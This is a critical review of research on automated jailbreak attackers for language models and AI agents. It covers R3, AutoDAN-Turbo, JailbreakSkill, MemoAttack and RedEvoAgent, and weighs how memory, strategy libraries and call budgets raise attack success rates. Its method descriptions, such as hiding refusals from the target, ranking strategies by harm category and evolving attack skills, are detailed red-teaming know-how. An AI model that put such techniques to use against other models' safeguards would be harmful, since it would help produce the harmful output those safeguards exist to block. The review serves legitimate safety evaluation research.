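
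Repetition also does little for some attacks. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested SAGE, a defence that tells the target to assess a request before answering it. Sending 100 copies of a request with random character changes succeeded on at most 3% of goals against three small open models. An attack that presents the request as a programming task succeeded on less than 5% of goals when sent once, but on 67%, 22% and 15% for the three models when sent 100 times. In a further test on the model with the 15% rate, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual tries but still failed to protect against 12 of 100 goals.

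The experiments had to be rerun because the first results were invalid. The target had always chosen its most probable words and the programming attack had always used the same text, so the 100 tries were in effect one try repeated. The formula for n tries applies only if the tries differ.

### Two histories of one conversation

R3 (Reject, Remember, Retry) is a *multi-turn* attacker, meaning it works towards a harmful answer over a conversation. The target's earlier refusals remain in the conversation and may make it more likely to refuse again. PAIR and TAP avoid this difficulty because their targets answer each prompt afresh.

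Novikova and colleagues published their solution, R3, in October 2026. After every exchange, a judge scores how much harmful content the answer reveals, from 0 to 100. If the score doesn't beat the best so far, R3 removes the exchange from the conversation the target sees. A separate model then updates the attacker's summary of failed attempts and of the directions still open, and the attacker uses that summary to write its next message. R3 can remove exchanges because a program that calls a model usually sends the whole conversation each time. A provider could prevent this by keeping its own record of refusals.

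The limit of 20 calls per run includes calls for exchanges that R3 later removes. The researchers kept this limit while removing parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones matter. ASR@5 again allows five runs per goal.

| Version | Failed turns in the target's view | What the attacker works from | ASR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R3 | Removed | Summary, including reasons for failure | 51.1% |
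| Remembered feedback, no summary | Removed | Conversation plus the judge's reasons | 48.3% |
| Rejection, no memory | Removed | Conversation without the failed turns | 36.1% |
| No rejection | Kept | Summary, including reasons for failure | 35.6% |

The full system, which hides refusals from the target but lets the attacker remember them, did about 15 points better than either version that lacked one of these features. The researchers didn't test a version without both, so the table can't show whether either one helps by itself. The form of the memory seems to matter much less, since passing on the judge's reasons recovered most of the gain.

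These percentages are imprecise. Each is the average of two success rates, one for GPT-4o on 90 HarmBench goals and one for a small Llama 3 model on 15 other goals. A single goal on the Llama list moves the average by 3.3 points, more than the difference between the top two rows. If the goals are a random sample, each figure is uncertain by roughly 13 points either way. All four versions attacked the same goals, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable, but the size of the 15-point gap is still quite uncertain.

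### Is it only resampling?

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents the rival explanation most directly. As Novikova and colleagues summarise it, repeated sampling may largely explain why multi-turn attacks appear to work better than single prompts. An attacker that backs up after a refusal and tries again samples another of the target's possible answers. If this resampling accounts for its success, a much simpler attacker with the same number of calls should do about as well.

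*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) independently supports part of this. The researchers ran five multi-turn attacks with up to 50 calls per goal, and again with at most ten calls, no restarts and few retries. Under the tighter limits, ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 60% to 24% against a large Llama 3 model and from 35% to 15% against GPT-5, while Crescendo's stayed at about 24% against GPT-5. In a separate test, they ran Crescendo's single fixed strategy repeatedly, with enough randomness to produce different conversations each time. It eventually did about as well as an attacker that worked through a list of distinct strategies.

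But resampling doesn't fully explain their results. The two attacks that did best with few calls and strict judging both generate each message in response to the conversation so far, while the other three use messages planned in advance. The attacks also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that feedback helps.

A skilled attacker may not need a conversation, though. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to jailbreak another AI agent peaked at 73.1% success on the hardest tasks with one message and 77.4% with up to three.

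Novikova and colleagues accept that R3 does a lot of resampling. About half of its attempts end in rejection, and only 15% to 21% of rejections lead straight to a turn that R3 keeps. They call the system "limited rejection sampling with memory". They base their argument that memory adds something on a comparison with other attackers and on the ablation.

Against GPT-4o, one R3 run of up to 20 calls succeeded on 24.4% of HarmBench goals, while the best of the other attackers reached 15.6% in five runs totaling up to 100 calls. The paper's discussion reports this pattern for four of the six targets, but its results table supports only three: GPT-4o, its smaller version and a large Llama 3 model.

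However, the other attackers did suspiciously badly. Crescendo, for example, succeeded on at most 12.2% of these goals against GPT-4o in five runs. Zhang, Wei and colleagues got 67.3% from Crescendo against GPT-4o on their HarmBench goals, with at most ten calls per goal and three judges that all had to agree. The two studies used different attacker models, judges and selections of goals, any of which could explain the difference. But R3's lead over a weak version of Crescendo is weak evidence of how it would compare with a strong one.

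The ablation is better evidence because it holds the attacker, the judge and the maximum number of calls constant. The attacker that forgot its rejections did 15 points worse than the one that remembered them, although the paper's discussion gives the difference as 20. If only the number of attempts mattered, the two should have performed equally well. The test in *Adaptive Adversaries* that hid earlier attempts from the attacker also suggests that remembering refusals helps.

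Even so, the memory may help mainly by preventing repetition. An attacker with no record of a failed message is likely to write a similar one, as Novikova and colleagues suggest. A plain list of failed messages, without reasons, might provide the same benefit, and so might a random source of variety, such as the one in Best-of-N jailbreaking. Novikova and colleagues tested neither, and they leave a comparison with single-turn Best-of-N at the same budget to future work. GPT-Red offers a separate comparison of sequential and independent queries.

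Newer targets seem to share the weakness that R3's deletions exploit. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) gave five more turns to attacks that had failed after five. They continued some from the full conversation and others from its most promising point, after cutting earlier messages that they could remove without losing progress. With an attack called X-Teaming, the final success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was 22.0% from the full conversation and 33.9% from the shortened one. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rates were 54.7% and 63.5%, respectively.

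Returning to the same promising point with all the earlier history produced only 25.1% and 54.7%, so the shorter history seems to help. But to find out which messages to cut, the attacker has to replay parts of the conversation to the target, which adds calls and gives it more samples to choose from. Wei and colleagues also point out that a message the target no longer needs to see may still have taught the attacker what to ask next.

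### What R3 was not built to remember

All of R3's results depend on a single judge, which both guides the attack and decides whether it has succeeded. Relying on one judge can make a large difference. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues required three judges to agree, the success rate of one attack against GPT-5 fell from 71% to 12%. The judge's scores also guide R3 poorly once the target has begun to engage with a request. Runs that had scored 80 or more without succeeding went on to succeed 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for runs that had peaked between 40 and 60. A very high score leaves almost no room for improvement, so R3 uses up its remaining retries rejecting turns.

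The only attackers were two Mistral models from February 2024, and most of the targets were also from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about current models, and a stronger attacker might gain more or less from the same notes.

R3 may also miss some successes because it starts each run without notes. Against GPT-4o on HarmBench, one run succeeded on 24.4% of goals and five runs together on 42.2%. If the runs were independent and every goal had the same chance of success, five runs would have reached 75%. R3 evidently fails repeatedly on some goals. It also doesn't carry notes from one goal to another, so the ablation can't show whether an attacker that has worked through 89 goals would do better on the ninetieth.

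## AutoDAN-Turbo: a library of strategies built across requests

R3 discards its notes at the end of every run, but *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker that keeps them. The attacker turns an improvement on one goal into a named strategy, adds it to a library, and searches the library when it attacks other goals. It can start with an empty library and doesn't need people to suggest strategies.

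### How the library grows

Besides the target, the system uses an attacker model that writes prompts, a scorer that rates the target's answers, and a summariser that writes up strategies. It works like this:

1. In a warm-up, the attacker model tries each of 50 requests up to 150 times without any strategies, and the scorer rates every answer.
2. The program picks two attempts on the same request at random. If one scored higher, the summariser compares the prompts and describes what the better one did differently.
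3. The description goes into the library as a strategy, with a name, a definition and the better prompt as an example. The program files it under the answer that the *worse* prompt received.
4. On a new goal, the attacker model writes its first prompt without help. Once the target has answered, the program finds the stored answers that most resemble this one, and selects the strategies that raised the score most.
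5. Whenever an attempt scores higher than the one before it, the summariser looks for a new strategy to add.

Liu and colleagues reason that if a target's answer resembles an earlier one, the change that helped then may help again. If the best strategy found this way had raised the score by more than five points, the attacker model must use it. If the gains were between two and five points, it may combine several strategies. If they were all smaller, it must avoid those strategies and invent a new one.

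AutoDAN-Turbo defines a strategy as any text whose addition raises the score, so the library can grow without human judgement. But each entry is based on a single comparison. If the scorer overrates one answer, the summariser will describe a strategy that doesn't exist, and choosing strategies by the size of their gain makes these errors more likely to be selected.

Filing strategies by the target's answer also means the library can't help with the first call. In a one-shot evaluation, AutoDAN-Turbo would therefore do no better than the same attacker model without a library.

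### The 2024 results

After the warm-up, Liu and colleagues ran the attacker over the 400 text goals in HarmBench five times, with up to 150 tries per goal in each run. They then froze the library and tested it on the same 400 goals. With a large Llama 3 model as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 88.5% of goals against GPT-4-1106-turbo, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. Its average across eight targets was 57.7%. Rainbow Teaming, which chooses among eight fixed strategies, was the best of the other attackers with an average of 33.1%, and TAP averaged 26.0%. The "74.3% higher" success rate in the paper's abstract is the relative difference between 57.7% and 33.1%. The absolute difference is about 25 percentage points.

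AutoDAN-Turbo did much worse against Anthropic's models, especially the later ones. With a smaller attacker model, it succeeded on 14.5% of goals against Claude 1, compared with 5.0% for the bare requests. Against Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, its success rates were only 3.0% and 1.6%, about the same as the 2.0% for bare requests. An attacker that gets flat refusals almost every time has few improvements to store, so it may never start learning.

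Liu and colleagues also tested adding seven human-designed strategies from academic papers. Adding these to the empty library at the start raised the success rate against GPT-4-1106-turbo from 88.5% to 90.2%. When they instead waited until the attacker had gone 3,000 attempts without finding anything new, the rate rose to 93.4%, and the library grew from 56 strategies to 70. They attribute the larger gain to the greater number of combinations a full library allows. The result for the smaller attacker model is less clear. The paper reports a rise from 73.8% to 81.9% against the same target, but that attacker reached 83.8% in the main results without any human strategies.

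To test whether a library works with other models, AutoDAN-Turbo built one with 21 strategies, using a small Llama 2 model as both attacker and target, and then froze it. With the same attacker, the library succeeded on 27.5% of goals against the original target and on 31.8% to 48.0% against six others. The rates against the other six are probably higher because the small Llama 2 model is unusually hard to attack. The attacker model also made a large difference. Against Gemini Pro, the 21 strategies succeeded on 48.0% of goals when the small Llama 2 model used them and on 64.4% when the large Llama 3 model did.

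Liu and colleagues then let the 21-strategy library keep growing on the new targets. Across the 42 combinations of a new attacker model and a target, this raised the success rate by 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points, averaging 2.2. Kurakin and colleagues measured a much larger gain of 30 points when they turned memory on, but they started with an empty store rather than 21 strategies.

### Library or iterations?

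The final test reuses the requests used to build the library, and every library entry contains a prompt that had improved the score on one of them. The attacker could therefore retrieve a prompt that had already raised the score on the request it is attacking, in which case the test would measure memory for particular prompts more than skill at writing new ones. A second test, on requests from four other collections, makes this less worrying because the success rate was less than four points lower than on HarmBench. The real loss is larger if those requests are easier than HarmBench's, but it would be surprising if stored prompts alone did this well on requests they weren't written for.

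It is harder to establish whether the library causes the high success rates, because Liu and colleagues report no run with the library switched off. They do compare AutoDAN-Turbo with PAIR and TAP at equal numbers of calls to the target, counted while the library is still growing. The table shows averages over seven targets, calculated from their results for each target.

| Calls per goal | AutoDAN-Turbo | TAP | PAIR |
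|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2% | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| 15 | 20.9% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| 25 | 36.1% | 22.6% | 21.4% |
| 75 | 45.3% | 22.6% | 21.4% |
| 125 | 52.5% | 22.6% | 21.4% |

With ten calls per goal, AutoDAN-Turbo was only about three points ahead of TAP. Most of its final lead appeared later, as it kept improving after the other two attackers had stopped. An attacker with memory could produce this pattern because it uses its early calls to gather lessons and applies them in later ones.

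But it's strange that PAIR and TAP gained nothing from 100 extra calls, since even plain repetition usually helps. This may be because Liu and colleagues set their models to always choose the most probable text. If that setting also applied to PAIR and TAP, restarting either one would repeat the same search. AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks would still vary, because its instructions change as the library grows. Part of the library's advantage would then come from variety, which an attacker can also get by choosing its words more randomly. TAP's plateau at 38.8% against Gemini Pro also conflicts with the paper's main results, in which it succeeded on 57.4% of goals.

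The frozen library did save many calls. In the final test, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 calls per success, compared with 51.7 for TAP and 52.6 for PAIR. Each average covers only the goals on which that attacker succeeded, so the three sets of goals differ. The averages also leave out the calls used to build the library, which number 50,000 for the last row of the table. At a saving of 45 calls per success, the library would need about 1,100 successes to offset them, although some of the 50,000 calls were successful attacks. Someone who downloads a finished library doesn't have to make those calls.

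### The retest of August 2026

Wen and colleagues compared their own attacker, JailbreakSkill, with AutoDAN-Turbo and other attackers on eight targets. With at most ten calls to the target per goal, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 33.6% of AdvBench goals and 29.6% of HarmBench goals. TAP, which retains nothing from one goal to the next, succeeded on 70.9% and 54.6%.

Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 30 calls on five of the targets. The averages below cover those five targets at both budgets.

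| Goals | Calls per goal | AutoDAN-Turbo | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 10 | 26.5% | 62.8% |
| AdvBench | 30 | 52.5% | 75.1% |
| HarmBench | 10 | 17.9% | 39.8% |
| HarmBench | 30 | 39.7% | 51.1% |

AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate about doubled with the larger budget, and its gap to TAP shrank by more than a third on AdvBench and by almost half on HarmBench. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on HarmBench, AutoDAN-Turbo overtook TAP, 51.8% to 42.5%. The budget evidently matters a lot, but ten calls should be enough for an attacker with a mature library, since Liu and colleagues' version needed only 6.7 calls per success.

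The library in the retest was probably far from mature. Wen and colleagues allowed two warm-up rounds and three rounds of further learning, with at most six tries in each, while Liu and colleagues had allowed up to 150 tries at a time. Five rounds of six tries use 30 calls, the whole budget for one goal. If the software runs the rounds in that order on each goal, the warm-up takes the first 12 calls, and an attacker that has to stop after ten never uses its library. That would explain both the poor result with ten calls and the sharp rise with 30. It would also mean that the ten-call test compared TAP with a simpler memoryless attacker.

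The software may be another cause. Wen and colleagues used a version of the program from a collection of 37 attacks, not the original. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had published that collection in January in *OpenRT*, where they describe AutoDAN-Turbo as genetic and gradient-guided. It is neither, and they may have confused it with an older attack called AutoDAN. In their own tests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 21.5% of goals against GPT-5.2, one of the two most resistant of their 20 models, but on none against Llama 4 Scout, where PAIR succeeded on 89.5%. An attack that was merely weak would do worse against the more resistant model, so this pattern suggests a fault in the program or its settings. Any such fault can't have affected the August retest in the same way, since AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 70% of AdvBench goals there against a Llama 3.3 model.

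Attacking many goals at once can also weaken an attacker that learns. Wang and colleagues' program attacks up to 25 goals in parallel, which saves time and makes no difference to TAP. But an attacker that shares a library across goals can't use lessons from goals still in progress.

Newer targets don't explain the reversal, because TAP also won against Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, by 92.7% to 70.0% on AdvBench. The attacker model's small size isn't a convincing explanation either, because TAP used the same model, and Liu and colleagues had obtained good results with one of about the same size.

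Pruning gives TAP an advantage because the limit on calls to the target doesn't count calls to the attacker's own models. In the ten-call test, TAP averaged 38.8 calls per goal to its own models for writing and pruning prompts, compared with 17.6 for AutoDAN-Turbo. This extra computation suits a real attacker who has plenty of computing power and fears suspension after a few suspicious requests, but it means the test partly compares computing effort.

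The retest is therefore good evidence that TAP makes excellent use of a few calls, but weak evidence about the value of a large strategy library. The 2024 comparison is biased in AutoDAN-Turbo's favor if PAIR and TAP really did repeat themselves. In both studies, the researchers were also testing their own attacker and set up its rivals themselves. No one has yet fairly tested AutoDAN-Turbo's memory by running the same program with the library on and off, using the same attacker model and budget.

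### Other ways to organise a memory

Several other attackers differ in what they store in memory and when they use it. RedAgent, also from 2024, stores abstract strategies and uses them to fit an attack to the target's context, so a lesson doesn't have to be a prompt that worked. GALA separates lessons about tactics, which it carries to new goals, from wording changes that help only with the current goal. JailExpert starts from records of earlier attacks and groups similar ones, which reduces the need for a long warm-up. PLAGUE uses stored strategies to plan whole conversations, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo uses them for single prompts.

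All these designs need a way to choose the right memory for a new goal. AutoDAN-Turbo bases the choice on the target's answer, but some recent targets often give none.

### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 under four kinds of attack

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 goals in ten categories of harm. He added Fable 5.1 some months later. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated the answer harmful.

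Franco used four families of attack. TAP ran with a small tree, three levels deep. PAIR ran up to eight streams of 12 steps. PAP, short for Persuasive Adversarial Prompts, rewrites a request once using a technique from human persuasion and doesn't react to the target's replies. H4RM3L applies fixed disguises, such as encoding the text or splitting it into pieces.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
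|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The PAIR runs covered only some of the goals, and a different subset for each model. For H4RM3L, Franco calculates the success rate per attempt, with six attempts per goal. The rate per goal would be at most 1.0% against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5, still far below TAP's. Franco's judges saw only the answers that a first scorer had flagged, so all these figures may omit some successes.

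None of the four families learns across goals. TAP and PAIR adapt only within a goal, while PAP and H4RM3L use only techniques that people had already developed. The study gives a large baseline for attacks without memory across goals on recent models. An attacker that learns across goals could succeed more often with the same budget, but how much more is unknown.

Fixed disguises would have badly misled a developer about the level of risk, but they would have ranked the first two models correctly, since Fable 5 resisted all four attacks better than Opus 4.8. The ranking is less stable once Fable 5.1 is included. On TAP and PAP together, it was the weakest of the three under Franco's rule, with 8.19% of attempts succeeding, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8. If two of the five judges are enough to count an attempt as successful, Opus 4.8 is narrowly the weakest. Franco also used a newer attacker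 model against Fable 5.1, which may have raised the success rate against it.

Much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from returning no answer. It answered only 56.1% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among the TAP attempts that got an answer, 9.7% succeeded against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. An empty answer is a valid refusal, so there is no reason to exclude it from a safety score. It might also work particularly well against AutoDAN-Turbo, which would have no text to match when searching its library.

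An attacker that tallied its successes by topic could have learned a lot from these targets. Across TAP and PAP, Fable 5.1 complied in 45.6% of attempts to get help with psychological manipulation, more than five times its average. Opus 4.8 complied in 26.7% of attempts involving phishing and ransomware, while Fable 5.1 never did. A little over half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first of its three steps. The choice of opening prompt therefore matters a great deal, and it is the only choice AutoDAN-Turbo makes without using its library.

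## JailbreakSkill and RedEvoAgent: the same attacker with and without experience

JailbreakSkill, which Wen and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps a running tally of how well each of its 16 strategies has worked. It ranks them before the first call, so it can use its experience to choose the opening prompt. RedEvoAgent, from the same month, turns its experience into written advice and applies it to goals it hasn't attacked before. Both teams also ran their attacker without that experience, a comparison missing for AutoDAN-Turbo.

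### How JailbreakSkill ranks its strategies

JailbreakSkill attacks a list of goals one after another. Each goal belongs to a category of harm, such as fraud, and the memory records every attempt by strategy and category. Before each call, the program scores every strategy j for the current category r:

score(j,r) = z̄(j,r) + 0.45 · √( ln N(r) / n(j,r) )

Here z̄(j,r) is the judge's average mark for strategy j in that category, n(j,r) is the number of times the attacker has tried it there, and N(r) is the total number of attempts there across all strategies. The first term is higher for strategies with a good record. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the attacker tries a strategy more often. The attacker first tries any strategy it hasn't yet used in the category. It never uses a strategy twice on the same goal, and it stops at the first success or after ten calls.

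Suppose the memory holds 100 attempts in a category, each marked from 1 to 5. A strategy that averages 3.0 over 40 attempts scores 3.15. Another that averages 2.6 over four attempts scores 3.08, so it ranks second. With the same average over only two attempts, it would score 3.28 and rank first, because two poor results are weak evidence that a strategy is bad.

The judge gives a 1 for a refusal and a 5 for full help, and only a 5 counts as a success. The tally averages these scores, so near misses also raise a strategy's rank. A strategy that always scores a 4 would never succeed, but it would rank above one that scores a 5 on half the goals and a 1 on the others. Near misses are common on some targets. One strategy that JailbreakSkill later wrote for itself succeeded on 3% of goals against the open model GLM 5.2, while 57 of the 67 answers scored a 3 or a 4.

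### Learned order against random order

To measure what the tally adds, Wen and colleagues compared it with using the same 16 strategies in random order. The table shows averages over eight targets, with at most ten calls to the target per goal. Their average number of calls counts each failed goal as ten, so the last column, calculated from the other two, averages only the successful goals.

| Goals | Order | Success rate | Calls per goal | Calls per success |
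|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Random | 63.9% | 5.98 | 3.7 |
| AdvBench | Learned | 72.0% | 4.14 | 1.9 |
| HarmBench | Random | 60.7% | 6.24 | 3.8 |
| HarmBench | Learned | 68.1% | 4.63 | 2.1 |

The learned order raised the success rate by seven or eight percentage points and roughly halved the number of calls per success. It beat the random order on all 16 combinations of target and goal list, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Wen and colleagues made no new calls for the random-order figures, but calculated them from their earlier test of each strategy on every goal. This method shouldn't favour either order on average.

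All 16 strategies together had succeeded on 72.6% of goals. If every goal counts equally, ten calls succeeded on about 62.5% in random order and about 70.3% in the learned order. The memory therefore closed roughly three quarters of the gap between ten randomly ordered calls and all 16 strategies.

The largest gain was against MAGIC-14B, a model that some of the same researchers had trained against an evolving attacker. On AdvBench, the success rate rose from 71.3% with strategies in random order to 95.6% in the learned order, and a success took about 1.1 calls. The likely reason is that one strategy works on nearly every goal, as in the earlier example with complete sharing. A random choice of ten strategies from 16 omits that strategy 37.5% of the time, whereas the tally soon puts it first.

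Random order is a weak baseline, though. A sensible attacker with no memory of this target might still start with the strategy that works best on most models, and Wen and colleagues didn't test a fixed order of that kind. Their results show that knowing which strategies work helps, but not how much of that knowledge has to come from the target. The library also contains a lot of knowledge that people had already gathered. Even in random order, it beat TAP on HarmBench, 60.7% to 54.6%, although it lost on AdvBench.

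### New strategies or more calls?

A tally can only reorder the strategies an attacker already has. Against GPT-5.4 on AdvBench, the learned order raised the success rate only from 10.2% to 13.9%, because few of the 16 strategies worked at all. JailbreakSkill therefore has a second stage that writes new strategies from its failures.

For each category of harm, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a sample of failed attempts. It judges whether the target recognised the request and refused, whether rewriting had lost the request's meaning, or whether the prompt gave too little context. It then revises an existing strategy, combines two, or invents a new one. The program keeps the new strategy if it succeeds on at least one goal where all earlier attempts had failed.

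Progress can be slow. On 123 fraud and theft goals that had failed against GPT-5.4, 16 new strategies in a row achieved nothing. The analysis found that the target understood the requests and kept refusing, so it recommended changing the prompt's format, not just its wording. The first attempt produced one near miss on three sample goals. A revised version became one of the seven strategies that Wen and colleagues selected because they succeeded on the most goals that had previously failed.

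With the second stage, the average success rate across five targets reached 74.2% on AdvBench, up from 56.7%, and 67.9% on HarmBench, up from 54.5%. But the second stage also raised the limit from 10 calls per goal to 30. Wen and colleagues ran several memoryless attackers at both limits, including ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside a scenario. Their results, averaged below over the same five targets, give a rough estimate of how much 20 extra calls help without learning.

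| Attacker | AdvBench, 10 calls | AdvBench, 30 calls | HarmBench, 10 calls | HarmBench, 30 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% | 74.2% | 54.5% | 67.9% |
| TAP | 62.8% | 75.1% | 39.8% | 51.1% |
| PAIR | 33.2% | 46.5% | 33.2% | 43.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1% | 57.5% | 45.7% | 63.5% |

JailbreakSkill gained 17.5 points on AdvBench, while the memoryless attackers gained between 12 and 17. With 30 calls, TAP still had a slightly higher success rate there than JailbreakSkill. On HarmBench, JailbreakSkill gained 13.4 points, less than ReNeLLM's 17.8. Most of the second stage's average gain could therefore come from the larger budget.

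GPT-5.4 is the main exception. On AdvBench, JailbreakSkill gained 48.6 points against it, three times as much as any memoryless attacker. Against the other four targets, JailbreakSkill gained 9.8 points on average and TAP gained 13.2. Something in the second stage clearly worked against GPT-5.4, but the advantage almost disappeared on HarmBench, where JailbreakSkill gained 14.2 points and ReNeLLM gained 14.0.

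Even the GPT-5.4 result may not be entirely due to experience. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the new strategies, while the other attackers used a much smaller model to write their prompts. Wen and colleagues divided the work this way because a leading model may refuse to write jailbreaks directly. But a strong model might invent good strategies without reading about any failures, and only a run with the same model and no failure records could rule this out.

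### The new strategies on other goals and models

The second-stage success rates come from the same goals that the new strategies were written to solve. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the seven most productive strategies on unseen goals. They wrote one prompt for each combination of strategy and goal, then sent it unchanged to the original target and to two models not used in the second stage, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM 5.2.

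| Unseen goals | Original target | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same list as before | 36.2% | 40.6% | 25.6% |
| Another list of 55 goals | 29.1% | 35.3% | 20.3% |

These are averages for a single call, so the strategies work beyond the goals that produced them. The best one against GPT-5.4 succeeded on 46.5% of unseen AdvBench goals in one try, while up to ten of the original strategies had succeeded on 13.9% of the full list. This makes it much more plausible that the second stage found a real weakness in GPT-5.4 rather than solving goals one by one.

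Transfer to other models was uneven. The same strategy did even better on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (77.2%) and GLM 5.2 (58.4%), but another strategy for GPT-5.4 fell from 44.4% on its original target to 22.2% on one model and zero on another. The high average on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is less impressive than it looks, because the original 16 strategies, tried in random order, had already succeeded on 94.1% of AdvBench goals against that model within ten calls. Without a single-call test of those strategies on the same goals, it's hard to say how much the new ones add.

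### MemoAttack: memory on and off at the same budget

JailbreakSkill's second stage lacks an equal-budget comparison, but a similar attacker, MemoAttack, has one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, using 150 AdvBench goals against the open model Qwen3.5, with at most 80 attempts per goal. MemoAttack searches through branching attempts, as TAP does, and can reuse, alter or invent strategies. It records partial progress and full success separately for each strategy, and retires strategies that stop working.

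MemoAttack succeeded on 93.3% of goals with its memory on and 72.0% without it. It succeeded on 34 goals only with memory, and on two only without it. When it picked strategies from the memory at random, it succeeded on 78.7%, so most of the benefit came from choosing well among the stored strategies.

In a longer run of 400 goals, the average number of attempts fell from 19.7 over the first 50 goals to 10.9 over the last 50. Zhang, Wang and colleagues shuffled the goals, so the decline is unlikely to be due to easier goals coming later. In a log covering 232 goals, one family of related strategies, shared across goals, accounted for 169 of the 294 successes that the program attributed to particular strategies.

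This is strong evidence that memory can help an attacker get past refusals. However, the version without memory is the same system with its central part removed, so an attacker designed to work without memory might do better than 72%. TAP, one such attacker, scored 52.7% in the same test, but it has done much better in other studies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested three targets, none of them a leading closed model, and didn't test whether a memory built on one target helps against another.

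### How RedEvoAgent learns

RedEvoAgent attacks AI agents, each made up of a model and a *harness*, the program that lets the model edit files and use other tools. In *RedEvoAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as harnesses, but ran other companies' models in them, such as MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The attacker is GPT-4o mini with seven jailbreak tools that each rewrite a request in a different way. It has up to 20 steps per case, and at each step it either applies a tool or sends the current prompt to the target. The only part of the attacker that changes with experience is its *skill*, a short document of advice that the program adds to its instructions.

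One of the two tests, Agent Security Bench (ASB), has 400 cases. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used 80 for training, 40 for validation and 280 for the final test. Learning works as follows:

1. The program measures how well each tool works by itself on the training cases.
2. The attacker tries the training cases without a skill, and the program records every step. For each success, it credits only the last tool used before the successful prompt.
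3. A stronger model, in most runs Claude Opus 4.8, reads the measurements and records, and writes a skill.
4. The attacker tries the validation cases with the new skill. The program keeps the skill only if it beats the best score so far.
5. The stronger model proposes further changes, for four rounds in all. Each time the program accepts one, the attacker tries the training cases again to produce new records.

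These steps don't use the test cases, but the test cases aren't entirely new. ASB combines 10 kinds of agent with 40 forbidden actions, so many of the test cases will share an agent or an action with a training case.

### No skill, one good tool, or an evolved skill

Against MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code, the attacker succeeded on 77.5% of the ASB test cases without a skill and on 93.2% with the skill it had developed. A general guide written by people raised the success rate only to 78.3%. The attacker's own skill also reduced the average number of tool calls per case from 3.0 to 1.8.

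But one of the seven tools, a disguise called FlipAttack, succeeded on 91.8% of these cases when used alone. The attacker with the skill beat that by only about four cases out of 280, which could easily be chance. The attacker without a skill did much worse than it would have by always using FlipAttack, so what the skill taught in this setting seems to have been mostly to use FlipAttack.

The results in the other settings are more favourable to the skill. The table covers the eight settings in which Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran the attacker both with and without a skill. The ASB figures are success rates, and those for AgentHarm, the second test, are average harm scores out of 100.

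| Test and harness | Model | Bare request | No skill | Best single tool | Evolved skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| ASB, Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.9 | 96.4 | 94.3 | 99.3 |
| ASB, Codex | MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.2 | 80.8 | 81.1 | 92.8 |
| ASB, Codex | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.1 | 97.9 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| AgentHarm, Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 |
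| AgentHarm, Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.7 | 34.3 | 67.9 | 74.3 |
| AgentHarm, Codex | MiniMax-M2.5 | 9.4 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 21.7 |
| AgentHarm, Codex | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.9 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 74.4 |

On average, the evolved skill beat the same attacker without a skill by 12 points and the best single tool by six. Picking the best tool with hindsight makes the second comparison harder for the skill to win, but the single-tool baseline also makes it easier, because it can't switch to another tool after a refusal. Still, the skill came first in all eight settings, so it probably does more than direct the attacker to one tool.

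Removing parts of the learning process helps to show where the gain comes from. With MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code on ASB, a skill based only on the tool measurements succeeded on 85.0% of cases. One based only on records of past attacks succeeded on 76.9%, no better than having no skill. GPT-4o mini tends to choose certain tools, so its records contain little evidence about the others, a bias that systematic measurement corrected.

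### Retrieving old attacks

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), an earlier attacker designed to target programming agents, looks up old attacks instead of condensing them into advice. It saves the full record of every successful attack. For each new case, it retrieves the three past successes with the most similar descriptions, with a small penalty for long attacks, and shows them to the attacker model.

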